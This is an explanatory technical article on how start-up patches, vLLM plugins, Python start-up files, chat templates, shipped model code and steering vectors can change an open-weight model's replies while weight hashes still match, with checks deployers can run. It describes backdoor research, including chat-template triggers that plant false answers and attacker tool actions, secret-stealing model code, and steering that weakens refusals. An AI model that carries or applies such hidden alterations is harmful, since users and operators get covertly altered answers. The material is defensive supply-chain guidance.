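# Patched model-serving images: how start-up patches change an open-weight model, and how deployers can check for them

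## Why identical weights can behave differently

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. Running one requires an inference engine, a program such as vLLM or SGLang that loads the weights and turns requests into output. Operators usually run the engine in a container started from a serving image, a package that holds the engine and the libraries it depends on. Many operators also alter the engine while the container starts. Such an alteration, called a runtime patch, can change what the model does even though the weight files remain byte-for-byte identical to the ones the publisher released.

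Suppose a company serves an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model on two GPUs. It starts from the official vLLM image, keeps the weights in a directory on the host machine, and adds a patch that runs at start-up. One of the engine's functions returns wrong results on the company's type of GPU, so the patch replaces it with a slower, correct one. The company has computed a hash of each weight file, a short value that changes if any byte of the file changes, and the hashes match those the publisher lists.

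### From request to reply

vLLM spreads its work over several processes. According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, a basic deployment has one API server, one engine core and one worker process for each GPU, so the company's server consists of four processes.

A customer's message reaches the API server as part of a conversation. A small program called a chat template combines the turns into the text the model receives and marks who wrote each one. A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number. Next, the engine core's scheduler picks the requests that will run in the next step and allots GPU memory for the results the engine has already computed on earlier tokens.

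Aleksa Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes the rest of the path through the engine's code as it stood in August 2025. The workers run a forward pass, a long chain of multiplications that applies the weights to the tokens. The first pass covers the whole prompt, and each later pass usually covers only the newest token. A pass produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A sampler uses these scores to choose one token according to the request's settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The engine adds the token to the reply, converts it to text and checks whether to stop. It stops at a length limit, a special end token, or a piece of text specified in the request, in which case it also cuts the reply off at that point. Otherwise, it runs another pass.

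The weights enter this sequence only in the forward pass, and code controls that step too. vLLM uses the model's configuration file to help select a model class, the engine code that sets the order of the multiplications. As the engine loads the weights, it splits them among the GPUs and, if the operator asks for it, quantises them, storing them at lower precision to save memory. According to vLLM, a model of 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 GB, and splitting it over 16 GPUs during loading leaves about 50 GB on each. By the same arithmetic, the company's model takes up about 16 GB, roughly half on each GPU. So even on a server that nobody has tampered with, the contents of GPU memory differ from the file whose hash the company checked.

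The limit of the weight check is easy to write down. Let the reply be

y = E(W, x, s)

where W is the weights, x the conversation, s the settings (including the random numbers the sampler draws) and E everything the engine does. If two servers have the same weight hash, they have the same W for all practical purposes. E and s remain free to differ, and the hash carries no information about either.

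Guided decoding, an ordinary vLLM feature, shows how identical weights can behave differently. A user supplies a grammar or a list of permitted answers, and the engine sets the score of every token outside it to minus infinity before the sampler runs. Gordic's example gives the model the sentence "The weather is beautiful" and permits two answers, "Positive" and "Negative". A model that would have continued the sentence can now return only one of those two words, with the same weights. The user asked for this restriction, but a patch to the same code could impose one on every request without changing the weight hash.

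### Images, layers, tags and digests

A hash of the weights does not cover the code that runs the model, so the next step is to hash that code too. Container images partly allow this.

The Kubernetes documentation page *Images* defines a container image as data that packages an application with all its software dependencies. An image consists of layers, each of which records a set of files added, changed or deleted. Docker's *Understanding the image layers* gives the example of a Python application with separate layers for basic commands, Python, a list of required libraries, the libraries themselves and the application's source code. A finished layer never changes. When a container starts, the container software stacks the layers into a single file system and adds a writable directory for that container alone. A program inside the container can therefore overwrite the engine's files at boot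 without changing the image, because the new versions are saved in the writable directory.

The company adds its patch as an extra layer on top of the official image, the method that vLLM's *Using Docker* recommends for optional dependencies. The image does not contain the weights. vLLM's sample commands mount them from a directory on the host, so the image and the weights have separate hashes.

Operators refer to an image by a tag or by a digest. A tag is a label such as "latest" or "v0.11.0", and whoever controls the registry, the server that distributes the image, can move it to a different image at any time. A digest is a cryptographic hash of the image's content, so it always identifies the same image. Kubernetes warns that when a tag moves, a cluster can end up running old and new code side by side, and that naming the image by digest prevents this. Docker's *Image digests* explains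 that a tag that supports several types of processor points to a list of images, and that the list has its own digest, different from the digest of any image on it. A deployer therefore has to know whether they recorded the digest of the list or of an image.

The digest covers more than program files. Under the Open Container Initiative (OCI) image specification, the identifier comes from a hash of the image's configuration, which holds defaults such as the start-up command. An operator can override these defaults at launch. *Building Clean, Maintainable vLLM Modifications Using the Plugin System* (2025), by Dhruvil Bhatt, an engineer at Amazon's machine-learning service AWS SageMaker, recommends a similar approach. Bhatt puts all of a team's patches into one image and uses an environment variable, a setting passed to the container when it starts, to select which ones take effect. His two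 sample launch commands name the same image, but the container runs unmodified vLLM if the variable is empty and a modified engine if it names a patch. This is convenient for a team that serves many models, but the two containers share a digest and could use the same weights, so a deployer who has verified the hashes of both the image and the weights still does not know which engine is running.

### Why operators patch, and the four ways open to them

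New hardware is one common reason for patching a serving engine. When vLLM (2025) introduced a plugin mechanism for hardware makers, it acknowledged that supporting a new type of chip often required invasive changes or patching. The adapter for Huawei's Ascend accelerators still relies partly on patches. vLLM's *Patch in vLLM Ascend* attributes this to hardware limitations and to the different release cycles of the adapter and the engine, and it calls patching a temporary solution. Contributors may patch only when there is no other way, and they must include a plan for removing each patch.

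Urgent bugs are another reason to patch. The company with the faulty operation cannot keep giving its customers wrong answers while a fix goes through public review and release. Other operators patch to add features that they want to keep private or that nobody else would want. *How to Build a vLLM Plugin* (2026), a Hugging Face community article by FlashHead's developers, describes how FlashHead replaces the last stage of the forward pass. An unmodified engine scores every token in a vocabulary of more than 128,000. FlashHead finds promising clusters of tokens and scores only the candidates inside them, which its developers say makes inference up to twice as fast. They also call the method approximate, so this patch alters next-token scoring by design, to increase speed rather than to tamper with the model.

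Bhatt compares four ways to make such changes. An operator can contribute the change upstream to vLLM, which he considers the cleanest option when possible. An operator can also keep a fork, a private copy of the engine's source code. vLLM merges hundreds of changes a week and sometimes releases new versions two weeks apart, so Bhatt thinks keeping a fork up to date soon becomes a full-time job. The other two options leave the engine's source code unchanged. A monkey patch replaces a function or class inside the running Python process, and a plugin is a separately installed package that the engine finds and runs at boot.

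| Way | Who reviews the change | Work when vLLM changes | Where the changed code sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute upstream | The vLLM community | Little, since the change ships with the engine | In the official release |
| Keep a fork | The operator | Merge, resolve conflicts, retest | In the engine's own files |
| Monkey patch | The operator | Compare copied code with the new version | In process memory, over unaltered engine files |
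| Write a plugin | The operator or the plugin's publisher | Retest against the new version | In a separate package, and in process memory if the plugin patches |

The difference between plugins and monkey patches is smaller than Bhatt, who prefers plugins, suggests. His main complaint is that monkey patching typically means copying a whole class or module to change ten lines, then keeping the copy in step with vLLM by hand. But some patches don't require this. The one in the FlashHead article saves a single method, wraps it in a few lines of new code and replaces the original with the wrapped version. Bhatt's own sample plugin assigns new methods to vLLM's classes while the process runs, so it is also a monkey patch, though more neatly packaged.

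A plugin does deliver a patch reliably, because vLLM loads general plugins in every process it creates, before that process does any other work. A monkey patch applied in one process may never reach the others. Bhatt also lists official support as a benefit, but according to vLLM's *Plugin System*, the project guarantees only documented interfaces, such as the one for registering a new model, and leaves it to plugin developers to keep up with everything else. A plugin that overwrites the engine's internals is therefore loaded through a supported mechanism, but those internals may change in the next release.

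The company chooses to write its own patch as a plugin that replaces one function. Its reviewers now need to read both the package that vLLM loads and the function that the package overwrites.

### Four sources of an unwanted change

The patches described so far all come from engineers with ordinary aims. Someone with other aims could use the same mechanism, and what a check can detect depends on where the change came from.

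If the company had instead downloaded a ready-made image that already contained the hardware fix, a malicious publisher could have put something else in it as well. The digest would still match, because the publisher computed it from the altered image. Digests protect against supply-chain tampering, as Docker says, but only against changes made after someone recorded a digest for an image they had reason to trust.

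When a build pipeline is compromised, the company's staff write and review a clean patch, but an intruder on the machine that builds the image adds code to the image. Rereading the source will not reveal the added code, and neither will checking the digest if the company takes it from the finished build. A deployer therefore needs evidence that connects the image to its source.

An employee who can edit the launch command may not need to modify the image to change the model's behavior. They can change an environment variable, mount a different file over one of the engine's own, or turn on an inactive patch already in the image. The weight hash and the image digest will still match their expected values.

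The last source of different behavior is a well-meant patch that does more or less than its author intended, with no attacker involved. Bhatt reports that a monkey patch to the scheduler often fails because the scheduler runs in the engine core, a separate process that keeps using the old version. According to the vLLM Ascend guide, its patches likewise reach the main process and the workers by default, but not the engine core. The guide also notes that if an operator runs an edited copy of vLLM, the version number may change automatically, and a patch written for the original number then does not work as expected. Bhatt's own sample patch adds a method to the scheduler that sorts requests by priority, but nothing in the published code calls it. An operator who installed the sample as printed would see a success message in the log, but requests would be scheduled as before.

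A patch can also change more than its author intended. If it replaces a whole class with a copy, the rest of that class stays at the version the author copied, so a bug that vLLM has since fixed can return. A single feature can also require changes in many places. FlashHead patches six components to make its faster scoring work, including the sampler, which it bypasses when the new code has already chosen the token.

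How much harm any of these changes can do depends partly on how the server responds when it detects a problem. A server fails closed if it refuses to serve when a check fails, and fails open if it carries on serving. FlashHead's developers publish their models under special architecture names, so vLLM fails closed by refusing to load them without the plugin. Bhatt's sample code fails open, because it logs an error and continues start-up when a patch cannot be applied. On the company's server, a failed patch would bring back the faulty operation, and customers would receive wrong results from a model whose weights match the published hashes.

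## Listing where code can enter before the first request

To find out which engine is running, the company first needs to list every route by which code can reach the server during boot, meaning the period from the container's creation to the first request the server accepts. For each route, the company records who can write to it and whether the image digest covers it. The list should include routes that nobody is known to have used to alter a model's behaviour, which is true of most of the routes below.

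### On the host, before the container starts

Docker and similar tools create containers through a lower-level program called a container runtime. The OCI runtime specification lets a container's configuration list hooks, programs that the runtime runs at fixed points in the container's life. Some hooks run before the container's first process starts and can change the files and devices available to it. Anyone who administers the host can add a hook, and doing so does not change the image digest.

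GPU servers usually depend on this stage. vLLM's sample commands for Nvidia hardware either select Nvidia's container runtime or request the GPUs as named devices. In both cases, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit on the host makes the GPUs and the host's driver libraries available inside the container. Every forward pass therefore relies on compiled code that is not in the image, so the company records the driver and toolkit versions with the image digest.

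An image can also attack the host. In July 2025 Nvidia disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in its container toolkit's own hooks that it had fixed in version 1.17.8. A hook with high privileges on the host accepted environment variables from the image, and researchers at the security firm Wiz showed that a malicious image could use this to escape its container and run code on the host. They didn't demonstrate a change to a model's replies, but an intruder who controls the host can reach every other container on it, so the company deploying the model also lists the other images that run on its machine.

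### The launch command

The launch command can mount files from the host in the container. A mounted directory hides anything in the image at the same path, so inspecting the image does not show what the engine will find there. vLLM's sample command mounts the user's entire Hugging Face cache, which may hold several models and the code that came with them. Any container that mounts the cache can change its contents unless the launch command marks the mount read-only, and so can anyone on the host with write access to the cache. The company mounts only the directory of the model it serves, and mounts it read-only.

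The first program to run inside the container is the entrypoint, often a short script that prepares the environment and then starts the engine. The digest covers the script, but the launch command can replace it. vLLM's instructions for developers include a launch command that does this, opening a command shell instead of starting the server. AMD's older vLLM images, now deprecated, open a shell by default, so the command that starts the server is not part of the image.

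An entrypoint script can also bring in code that its author never saw. FlashHead installs with a single pip command, and a script that ran such a command at boot without fixing a version would install whatever version the package index served at the time. The image digest would cover the command but not the package it downloads. The arguments after the image name also need checking, because some vLLM options, such as the one for API server middleware, specify Python code for the engine to import.

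Other parts of the command affect what can change the engine once the container is running. The standard CUDA image, for Nvidia GPUs, runs as root by default, so any process inside it can overwrite the engine's files. vLLM also prepares the image to run as an ordinary user (user ID 2000), which normally can't modify packages that root installed but still needs write access to its caches. The sample commands for AMD GPUs add a permission that lets one process inspect and alter another's memory, and those for Intel GPUs run the container in privileged mode, which removes most of its isolation from the host.

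Environment variables are harder to list because several programs read them. vLLM reads some, and plugins can define their own. According to the Hugging Face article on FlashHead, setting `FLASHHEAD_ENABLED` to 0 turns off the faster scoring but still lets the model load. The operating system's library loader searches the directories listed in `LD_LIBRARY_PATH` for compiled libraries. vLLM's image sets this variable if the operator turns on support for older Nvidia drivers, and the engine then loads compatibility libraries from the image.

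Python also reads environment variables. The release notes for Python 3.15 (9 October 2026) describe a new one called `PYTHON_LAZY_IMPORTS`. If an operator sets it to "all", Python by default delays loading a module until the program first uses the imported name. This makes programs start faster, but some monkey patches take effect when another file imports them, and these may never apply if nothing later uses the imported name.

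As with the start-up command, the digest covers only the default values that the image supplies for these variables.

### Python's start-up files

When the entrypoint starts the engine, Python can run other code before the first line of vLLM. The interpreter first imports a module called site, which adds the directories of installed packages, usually named site-packages, to the places where Python looks for code. The module also looks in those directories for files with the extension .pth, as described in Python's *site* documentation.

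A line in a .pth file normally names another directory to search. But if the line begins with "import" followed by a space or a tab, Python executes it as code. *PEP 829* (Warsaw, 2026), a proposal to reform these files, calls this ability a side effect of the implementation. Semicolons can join many statements, so a single import line can hold a whole program.

Python runs these lines every time it starts, even if the program never uses the package that installed the file. On the company's server they run before vLLM loads in the first process, and again in any engine core or worker process that starts a fresh interpreter. They also run when an administrator opens Python inside the container to look for them. A malicious release of the LiteLLM library ran its payload this way. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* notes that any later Python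 command triggered it.

The company therefore lists .pth files by reading the image's file system without starting the image's Python. An administrator who needs the interpreter can start it with the -S option, which skips the site module's automatic work. This option is unsuitable for running the server because it also leaves site-packages off the search path, so Python would not find vLLM in its usual place.

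An import line can have a legitimate purpose. Coverage.py, a tool that measures which lines of a program its tests run, uses a .pth file to start measuring inside every subprocess, as one of its developers explained in the discussion of *PEP 829* on Python's forum. Suppose the company finds this file in its image, left over from testing the hardware fix. The file is harmless, but a production server doesn't need it, so the company rebuilds the image without it.

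After processing the .pth files, Python tries to import sitecustomize, a module that system administrators use for local settings, and then usercustomize. Any code in these modules runs on import, and Python gives no message if either is missing. It looks for usercustomize in a package directory inside the user's home directory, and processes any .pth files there too. Running the container as user 2000 may not prevent this, because a user can usually write to their own home directory. The company sets `PYTHONNOUSERSITE`, which makes Python ignore that package directory.

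### What PEP 829 changes

Python's Steering Council, which makes final decisions about the language, accepted Barry Warsaw's proposal, PEP 829, on 24 April 2026, according to *What is PEP 829?* in the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. Python 3.15 is the first version to include the change.

The proposal leaves directory names in .pth files and moves start-up code to new files ending in .start. Each entry in a .start file has the form `pkg.mod:callable`, which names a function in an installed module. Python first adds all the directories from the .pth files to its search path, then calls each listed function without arguments. If a function fails, Python prints the error and continues, so a failed patch won't stop the server from starting unless the patch's author adds a check.

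Python 3.15, 3.16 and 3.17 still execute old import lines, and report that they are deprecated only in verbose mode. Versions 3.18 and 3.19 will ignore the lines silently, and version 3.20 will produce a warning. Under Warsaw's April draft, warnings would have started as soon as the three-year deprecation ended. The two silent years were added during the discussion of *PEP 829* to spare users warnings about packages that still support older versions of Python.

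If the company had installed its hardware fix through an import line, moving to an image with Python 3.18 would turn the fix off without any message. Any useful patch delivered that way carries the same risk. A .start file can have the same effect from version 3.15, because it disables the import lines in any .pth file with the same base name, so a reviewer has to read the two files together.

Even with this change, a malicious package can still run code at start-up through a .start file, as Warsaw acknowledges. When the Steering Council accepted *PEP 829*, it asked for the text to make explicit that this broader threat is unchanged. The council saw a concrete gain in letting reviewers inspect a declared function instead of an opaque string of code.

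Participants in the forum discussion disagreed over whether to call this a security benefit. One supporter pointed out that a package's file listing would now show that it contains start-up code, and that Python's audit hooks, which let a monitoring program observe events inside the interpreter, would probably make the code easier to identify. Another participant replied that both improvements help auditing but do not make installed packages any safer.

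The second view is more useful to a deployer. The proposal closes this surface only for import lines, although the Python Developer Tooling Handbook describes it as closing the surface over three releases. Warsaw designed the new process so that Python could one day apply a policy on which packages may run start-up code, but left the policy to a later proposal. Until such a policy exists, the company has to compare the files in the image with its own list of approved files.

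### Plugins that vLLM finds by itself

Once Python has started, vLLM looks for plugins, which installed packages declare through entry points. An entry point is a short record with a group, a name and a value that identifies one of the package's functions. vLLM searches all installed packages for entry points in the groups it recognises, so installing a package in the engine's environment can be enough to add code to the engine.

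vLLM now documents five groups. The Hugging Face article, published in April 2026, lists only four and gives the processes in which each one loads. Endpoint plugins, which add new web addresses to the API server, are the newcomer. The source code of vLLM version 0.23.0 has no function for loading them, and a user's forum post, *Community plugin library*, reports discovering them with version 0.26.0.

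| Group | Main purpose | Where it loads | Loads if `VLLM_PLUGINS` is unset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Registers new models; can also patch the engine | Every vLLM process | Yes |
| Platform | Adds support for new hardware | Every vLLM process | Yes |
| IO processor | Processes input and output for pooling models, which return values such as embeddings instead of text | The first process | Yes |
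| Stat logger | Records statistics | The first process | Yes |
| Endpoint | Adds web addresses to the API server | The API server | No |

Some plugins can do more than their group names suggest. A platform plugin chooses the class that vLLM uses for its worker processes, and can supply its own code for attention, the part of the forward pass that relates each token to earlier ones. Someone who controls a platform plugin can therefore change the model's computation as much as someone who edits the engine. One package can also declare several plugins. AMD's *vLLM-ATOM backend*, for instance, describes a package of optimised model components that installs both a platform plugin and a general plugin.

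Operators can restrict plugins with the `VLLM_PLUGINS` variable. If it is unset, vLLM loads every plugin it finds in the first four groups. If it contains names, vLLM loads only the plugins with those names. If it is set but empty, vLLM reads it as a list containing one empty name, which matches no plugin. An administrator who empties the variable to remove the restriction would therefore turn off every plugin, and on the company's server that would bring back the faulty operation.

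Endpoint plugins have a stricter rule because they expose new addresses to the network. vLLM loads one only if the operator has named it in `VLLM_PLUGINS`. If the plugin lists tasks it needs, such as text generation, the server must also support at least one of them.

This allowlist is useful, but vLLM 0.23.0 only compares each plugin's declared name with the names in the variable. It doesn't check which package the plugin came from or what its files contain. A package's author chooses the name, so a different package could declare one that the company has approved. The company therefore records the package, its version, the entry point's value and the hashes of its files alongside the name. The allowlist also has no effect on Python's start-up files, which run before vLLM reads the variable.

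The server's log is a poor substitute for this record. Version 0.23.0 lists plugins in the other groups at the ordinary log level, but it lists general plugins only in debug messages, which operators normally leave off. So a general plugin that prints nothing itself can load without appearing in a standard log. What happens when a plugin fails to load depends on the checks the company adds.

### Code shipped with the model

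vLLM includes code for many model architectures, but publishers of newer or unusual models often supply their own. A model's repository can contain Python files that define its computation, and an option called `trust_remote_code` gives the loading software permission to execute them. The files arrive with the weights, by download or from a mounted directory, so the image digest does not cover them. A check of the weight files alone misses them as well. The publisher can change them in a new revision, and anyone with write access to the model directory can change the local copy.

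Many deployers need this option. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) surveyed the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face and found that nearly half required users to execute custom code. They also cite a 2026 study by Siddiq and colleagues, which found more than 45,000 repositories with model code that runs automatically, across five platforms, none of which sandboxes the code.

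Li and colleagues demonstrated an attack through such files. They hid malicious logic in code that looked like an ordinary model definition. When a victim fine-tuned the model on private data, the code searched that data for secrets such as API keys and made the model memorise them. The attacker then extracted the secrets by querying the fine-tuned model. In the main setting, the attack recovered secrets character for character with a success rate above 98%.

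That experiment shows that model code can contain hidden logic that a user misses by thinking of the download as data. The experiment changed the weights during training, but during serving the same kind of file can define the forward pass, which would let its author alter replies directly while the weights stay the same. The company's model uses an architecture that vLLM already supports, so the company leaves `trust_remote_code` off. Its hash check covers every file in the model directory, including the chat template, which an attacker can also modify.

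### Compiled kernels from an earlier container

The last route is vLLM's cache of compiled code. When vLLM loads a model, it can use PyTorch, the library it runs on, to compile parts of the forward pass into kernels (small programs that run on the GPU), which it saves in a cache directory. A new container normally starts with an empty cache and has to compile everything again, so vLLM recommends mounting a storage volume at that directory. Later containers can then reuse the kernels that an earlier one compiled.

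Those kernels carry out part of the model's computation but are not part of the image or the weights. A host administrator can change them, and so can any container that mounts the volume with write access. A container with a different image or an unreviewed patch could therefore leave code there that the reviewed container later runs. Changing a model's behaviour this way is possible but has not been demonstrated.

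vLLM has rules for deciding when a cached result is out of date, but such rules guard against stale code. They do not establish who wrote it. The simplest precaution is to give each reviewed release its own empty volume and to let no other container mount it. The first start then takes longer, because the engine has to compile the model again. The company accepts the delay, partly because its hardware fix changes a function in the forward pass and it does not want to reuse kernels from before the fix.

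### The company's inventory

The company now has an entry for each route, roughly in the order the routes are used during boot. The third column lists the people and programs that could change each route, whether or not they have a reason to.

| Route | What the company finds or decides | Who can write to it | Does the image digest cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host hooks and driver libraries | NVIDIA Container Toolkit 1.17.8 or later; recorded driver version | Host administrators | No |
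| Mounted files | One model directory, mounted read-only | Host users with access to the directory; whoever edits the launch command | No |
| Entrypoint and arguments | The image's own entrypoint; no packages downloaded at boot | The image's builder; whoever edits the launch command | The script, but not a replacement or the arguments |
| Environment variables | `VLLM_PLUGINS` names only the hardware fix; `PYTHONNOUSERSITE` is set | The image's builder; whoever edits the launch command | Only the defaults in the image |
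| Python start-up files | One import line from Coverage.py, removed in a rebuild | Anyone who can add packages to the image; processes with write access to the package directories | Files in the image, but not files added or changed at boot |
| vLLM plugins | One general plugin, which contains the hardware fix | Anyone who can add packages to the image; processes with write access to the package directories | Plugins in the image, but not the choice of which ones load |
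| Code shipped with the model | `trust_remote_code` is off; the hash check covers every file in the directory | The model's publisher; host users with access to the directory | No |
| Compiled kernels | A separate volume for this release, empty at first start | The company's container; host administrators; any other container that mounts the volume | No |

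## Working out what a patch can do to the model

Now that the company knows where code can enter its server, it has to judge what each piece of code can do to the model's replies. That depends mostly on where in the handling of a request the code acts. For example, a patch to the sampler can affect every reply, while a patch of the same length to the part of the engine that records statistics may never affect one.

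Suppose the server answers questions for an electronics shop, and a customer asks how long they have to return a laptop. The shop's system prompt, the standing instructions that the server places before every conversation, includes the rule that customers may return any product within 30 days. The engine produces its answer in four steps, which split the earlier function E into smaller ones:

t = A(x)

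z = F(W, t)

k = S(z, s)

y = P(k₁, k₂, …)

As before, W is the weights, x is the conversation and s is the settings. The function A assembles the prompt tokens t, the forward pass F produces the list of scores z, the sampler S chooses each token k, and P turns the chosen tokens into the text y. A patch to any of these four functions could make the server answer "14 days" without changing the weight files.

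To find which function a patch changed, the company can send the same request to a patched and an unpatched engine and look for the first result that differs. Both engines should run at temperature zero so that neither samples tokens at random.

| Where the patch acts | What it can change | First difference from an unpatched engine |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling the prompt (A) | The instructions and conversation history the model receives | The prompt tokens |
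| Forward pass (F) | Tone, accuracy, willingness to refuse | The scores, on the same prompt tokens |
| Precision and attention (part of F) | Single words; the use of earlier parts of a long conversation | The scores, often slightly, or only on long prompts or certain hardware |
| Choosing the next token (S) | Which words can appear, and how often | The chosen token, on the same scores |
| Parsing and filtering (P) | The text or tool call that leaves the server | The text, on the same tokens |

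If a patch acts only on certain requests, ordinary test questions may never trigger it, and the comparison will then show no difference. A hostile patch in the engine's process could also falsify the results the engine records. The comparison works best for finding honest mistakes and patches whose authors did not expect it.

### Assembling the prompt

A patch at this stage can add, remove or reorder text before the model receives it. If it changed 30 to 14 in the shop's returns rule, the model would repeat the false rule even though the forward pass was working normally.

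*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of this kind of change. The researchers used GGUF files, which hold a model's weights, tokenizer settings and chat template together. Most chat templates are written in Jinja2, a language that supports conditions and loops, so a template can check what a user has written. The researchers added fewer than ten lines to each template. If the user's latest message contained a chosen phrase, the template placed a hidden instruction at the start of the prompt, before the operator's own instructions. Otherwise, the template produced the same text as the original.

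In one experiment, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but incorrect answers. The researchers tested eighteen models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions: with the original or the altered template, and with or without the phrase. This separates the effect of the altered template from any effect of the phrase.

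On average, the models answered 89.6% of questions correctly with the original template and no phrase, but only 14.8% with the altered template and the phrase. With just the phrase or just the altered template, accuracy changed by about 1.7 percentage points on average, which the researchers do not count as measurable degradation. Most of that change probably came from the wording of the phrase, since an altered template that does not find its phrase gives the model exactly the same prompt as the original.

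The wrong answers were also hard to spot. When asked what year Nikola Tesla moved to the United States, one model answered 1881 instead of 1884, in the same confident style it used for correct answers. A customer who was told "14 days" would have just as little reason to doubt it.

Models differed widely in how far they followed the hidden instruction. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, but Qwen3 4B fell only from 90.0% to 67.6%. Fogel and colleagues found that models that follow instructions more faithfully were easier to exploit, though they do not claim to have shown causation. A deployer should not expect a more capable model to resist a tampered prompt.

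The researchers ran the main experiments on llama.cpp, a popular engine for running models on ordinary computers, then repeated them with three of the models on Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Success rates stayed within 5% of the llama.cpp results on average. Three models is a small sample, but every engine renders the template before the forward pass, so there is little reason to expect a different result from the other fifteen models.

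Hidden instructions can also change what a model does with tools. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which models carry out tasks such as banking and booking travel, altered templates made three models perform the attacker's action in 61%, 69% and 19% of triggered cases. A defence that marks untrusted text had no measurable effect. It protects the model from instructions that arrive in emails and web pages, but the template's instruction was already in the system prompt when the task started.

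To test whether a model hub would detect the changes, the team uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. The hub's scanners flagged none of them. The scanners check for malware and for files that run code when a program loads them, and the altered templates contained neither. Hugging Face told the researchers in June 2025 that it did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability in its platform.

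These results come from an attack that resembles an engine patch but doesn't alter the engine. The attacker in the study could publish a file but had no control over the victim's servers. Someone who patches an engine has that control, and could insert the same text by replacing the function that renders the template. The model would receive the same tokens either way, so the study gives a fair idea of how strongly models would respond to such a patch.

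Altering the template inside a GGUF file changes the file's hash, even though the weights stay the same. A deployer can detect the change by checking the file against the publisher's hash or by comparing the template with the original. Many deployers have no such hash, however, because volunteers rather than the original publishers produce most GGUF files. A patch to the rendering function passes both checks because it leaves every model file unchanged. To catch it, the deployer has to compare the prompt tokens that the engine produced with those that the template should produce.

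Operators can also use templates to make a model safer, so a difference at this stage does not prove tampering. Fogel and colleagues wrote templates with protective instructions and combined them with a safety-oriented system prompt. Refusals of malicious requests rose by 12.5% on average, and the models still answered every harmless question in the test. They tested this on only one model per family.

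### An accidental change upstream of Grok

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Grok was a hosted model, run on xAI's own servers, so the public explanation depends on the company's own account.

xAI's apology, quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), blamed an update to a code path upstream of the bot and described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". Further details appear in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and brought in a set of deprecated instructions, which altered how Grok interpreted users' posts. It stayed active for 16 hours. xAI then removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

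Musk had earlier written that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". This is compatible with xAI's explanation, since an outdated instruction could make a model too compliant, but outsiders cannot test whether it did. If xAI's account is right, a hash of Grok's weights would have stayed the same throughout the 16 hours.

Instructions can also be added upstream of the engine, because the application that calls it often assembles part of the conversation. On the company's server, a leftover instruction in the shop's website code would reach the model without any patch to vLLM, and the engine's own template would render it correctly. The company therefore saves both the full conversation as the engine receives it and the tokens the engine makes from it.

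### Steering the forward pass

The company's model has 32 layers, which process the prompt in turn. After each layer, the model holds a list of 4,096 numbers for every token, called a hidden state or activation. Activation steering changes these numbers during computation:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the original hidden state, v is a list of the same length called a steering vector, and α sets the strength of the change. Researchers usually obtain v by comparing the model's hidden states on examples that show some trait with those on examples that do not. The later layers process h' instead of h, using their ordinary weights. This changes the final scores, so the model tends towards different words.

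vLLM has no built-in means of doing this. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, describe a plugin that adds it, which developers at IBM maintain. The operator writes a configuration file that gives the steering method, the strength, the layers and the location of the vector. When the server starts, vLLM mixes the plugin's code into the class that runs each GPU worker. The plugin works with `vllm serve`, the usual command for starting a vLLM server, and its developers report only a small slowdown.

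Ko and colleagues built the plugin partly so that service providers can patch a deployed model without taking it offline. It can also read hidden states without changing them, for instance to detect a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in text that the model was only supposed to process. By default, the plugin places its steering operation inside CUDA graphs, which are sequences of GPU operations that the engine records once and then replays. A more familiar method is to attach a function, called a hook, to one of the model's layers. A reviewer who only checks for hooks could therefore miss steering that runs from a recorded graph.

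Another plugin, *vLLM-lens*, comes from a UK government code repository and lets researchers studying how models work send steering vectors with individual requests. Installing it registers it as a general plugin, which vLLM loads by default. On a public server, this could let anyone who can send those extra parameters alter the forward pass for their own requests. The company avoids this risk by naming only its hardware fix in `VLLM_PLUGINS`.

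When vLLM splits each layer's work between several GPUs, the workers exchange partial results, and each ends up with the same hidden state. *vLLM-lens* reads that state from one worker but applies steering in all of them, as any steering patch on such a server must. If a badly written patch steered only one of the company's two workers, their copies of the hidden state would differ, and the model would continue from an untested mixture of steered and unsteered values.

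*Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of eight steering libraries and distribution platforms, including vLLM-lens. The audit found no signature or hash checks, full access to the model's hidden states and no monitoring at run time. The lack of signatures seems to apply to the vectors more than to every library's software, since the download page for vLLM-lens lists signed records that link its release to its source code. A company that approves a steering library still has to approve each vector separately.

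### Half a megabyte against sixteen gigabytes

A steering vector is tiny compared with the model it changes. Suppose a patch stores a separate vector for every layer of the company's model, with four bytes for each number:

32 × 4,096 × 4 bytes = 524,288 bytes, or about 0.5 MB

Together, the vectors are about 30,000 times smaller than the model's 16 GB of weights, which do not change. A vector for one layer takes up 16 KB, about as much as a few pages of plain text.

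An extra half megabyte will not stand out in GPU memory or in a serving image that holds several gigabytes of libraries. The slowdown will not stand out either, because steering all 32 layers takes about 131,000 additions per token, while the forward pass takes billions of multiplications.

Given the same prompt tokens, a steered engine will normally produce different scores from an unsteered one, usually by more than rounding can explain. The company can detect this difference only if it has a trusted engine for comparison and the steering is active on the requests it tries.

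### How steering affects refusals

Researchers have used steering to make models more truthful and better at following instructions. Steering can also make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, a side effect that several groups have measured since 2025. This matters even to an operator who trusts everyone involved, because much of the steering in these experiments had a harmless purpose.

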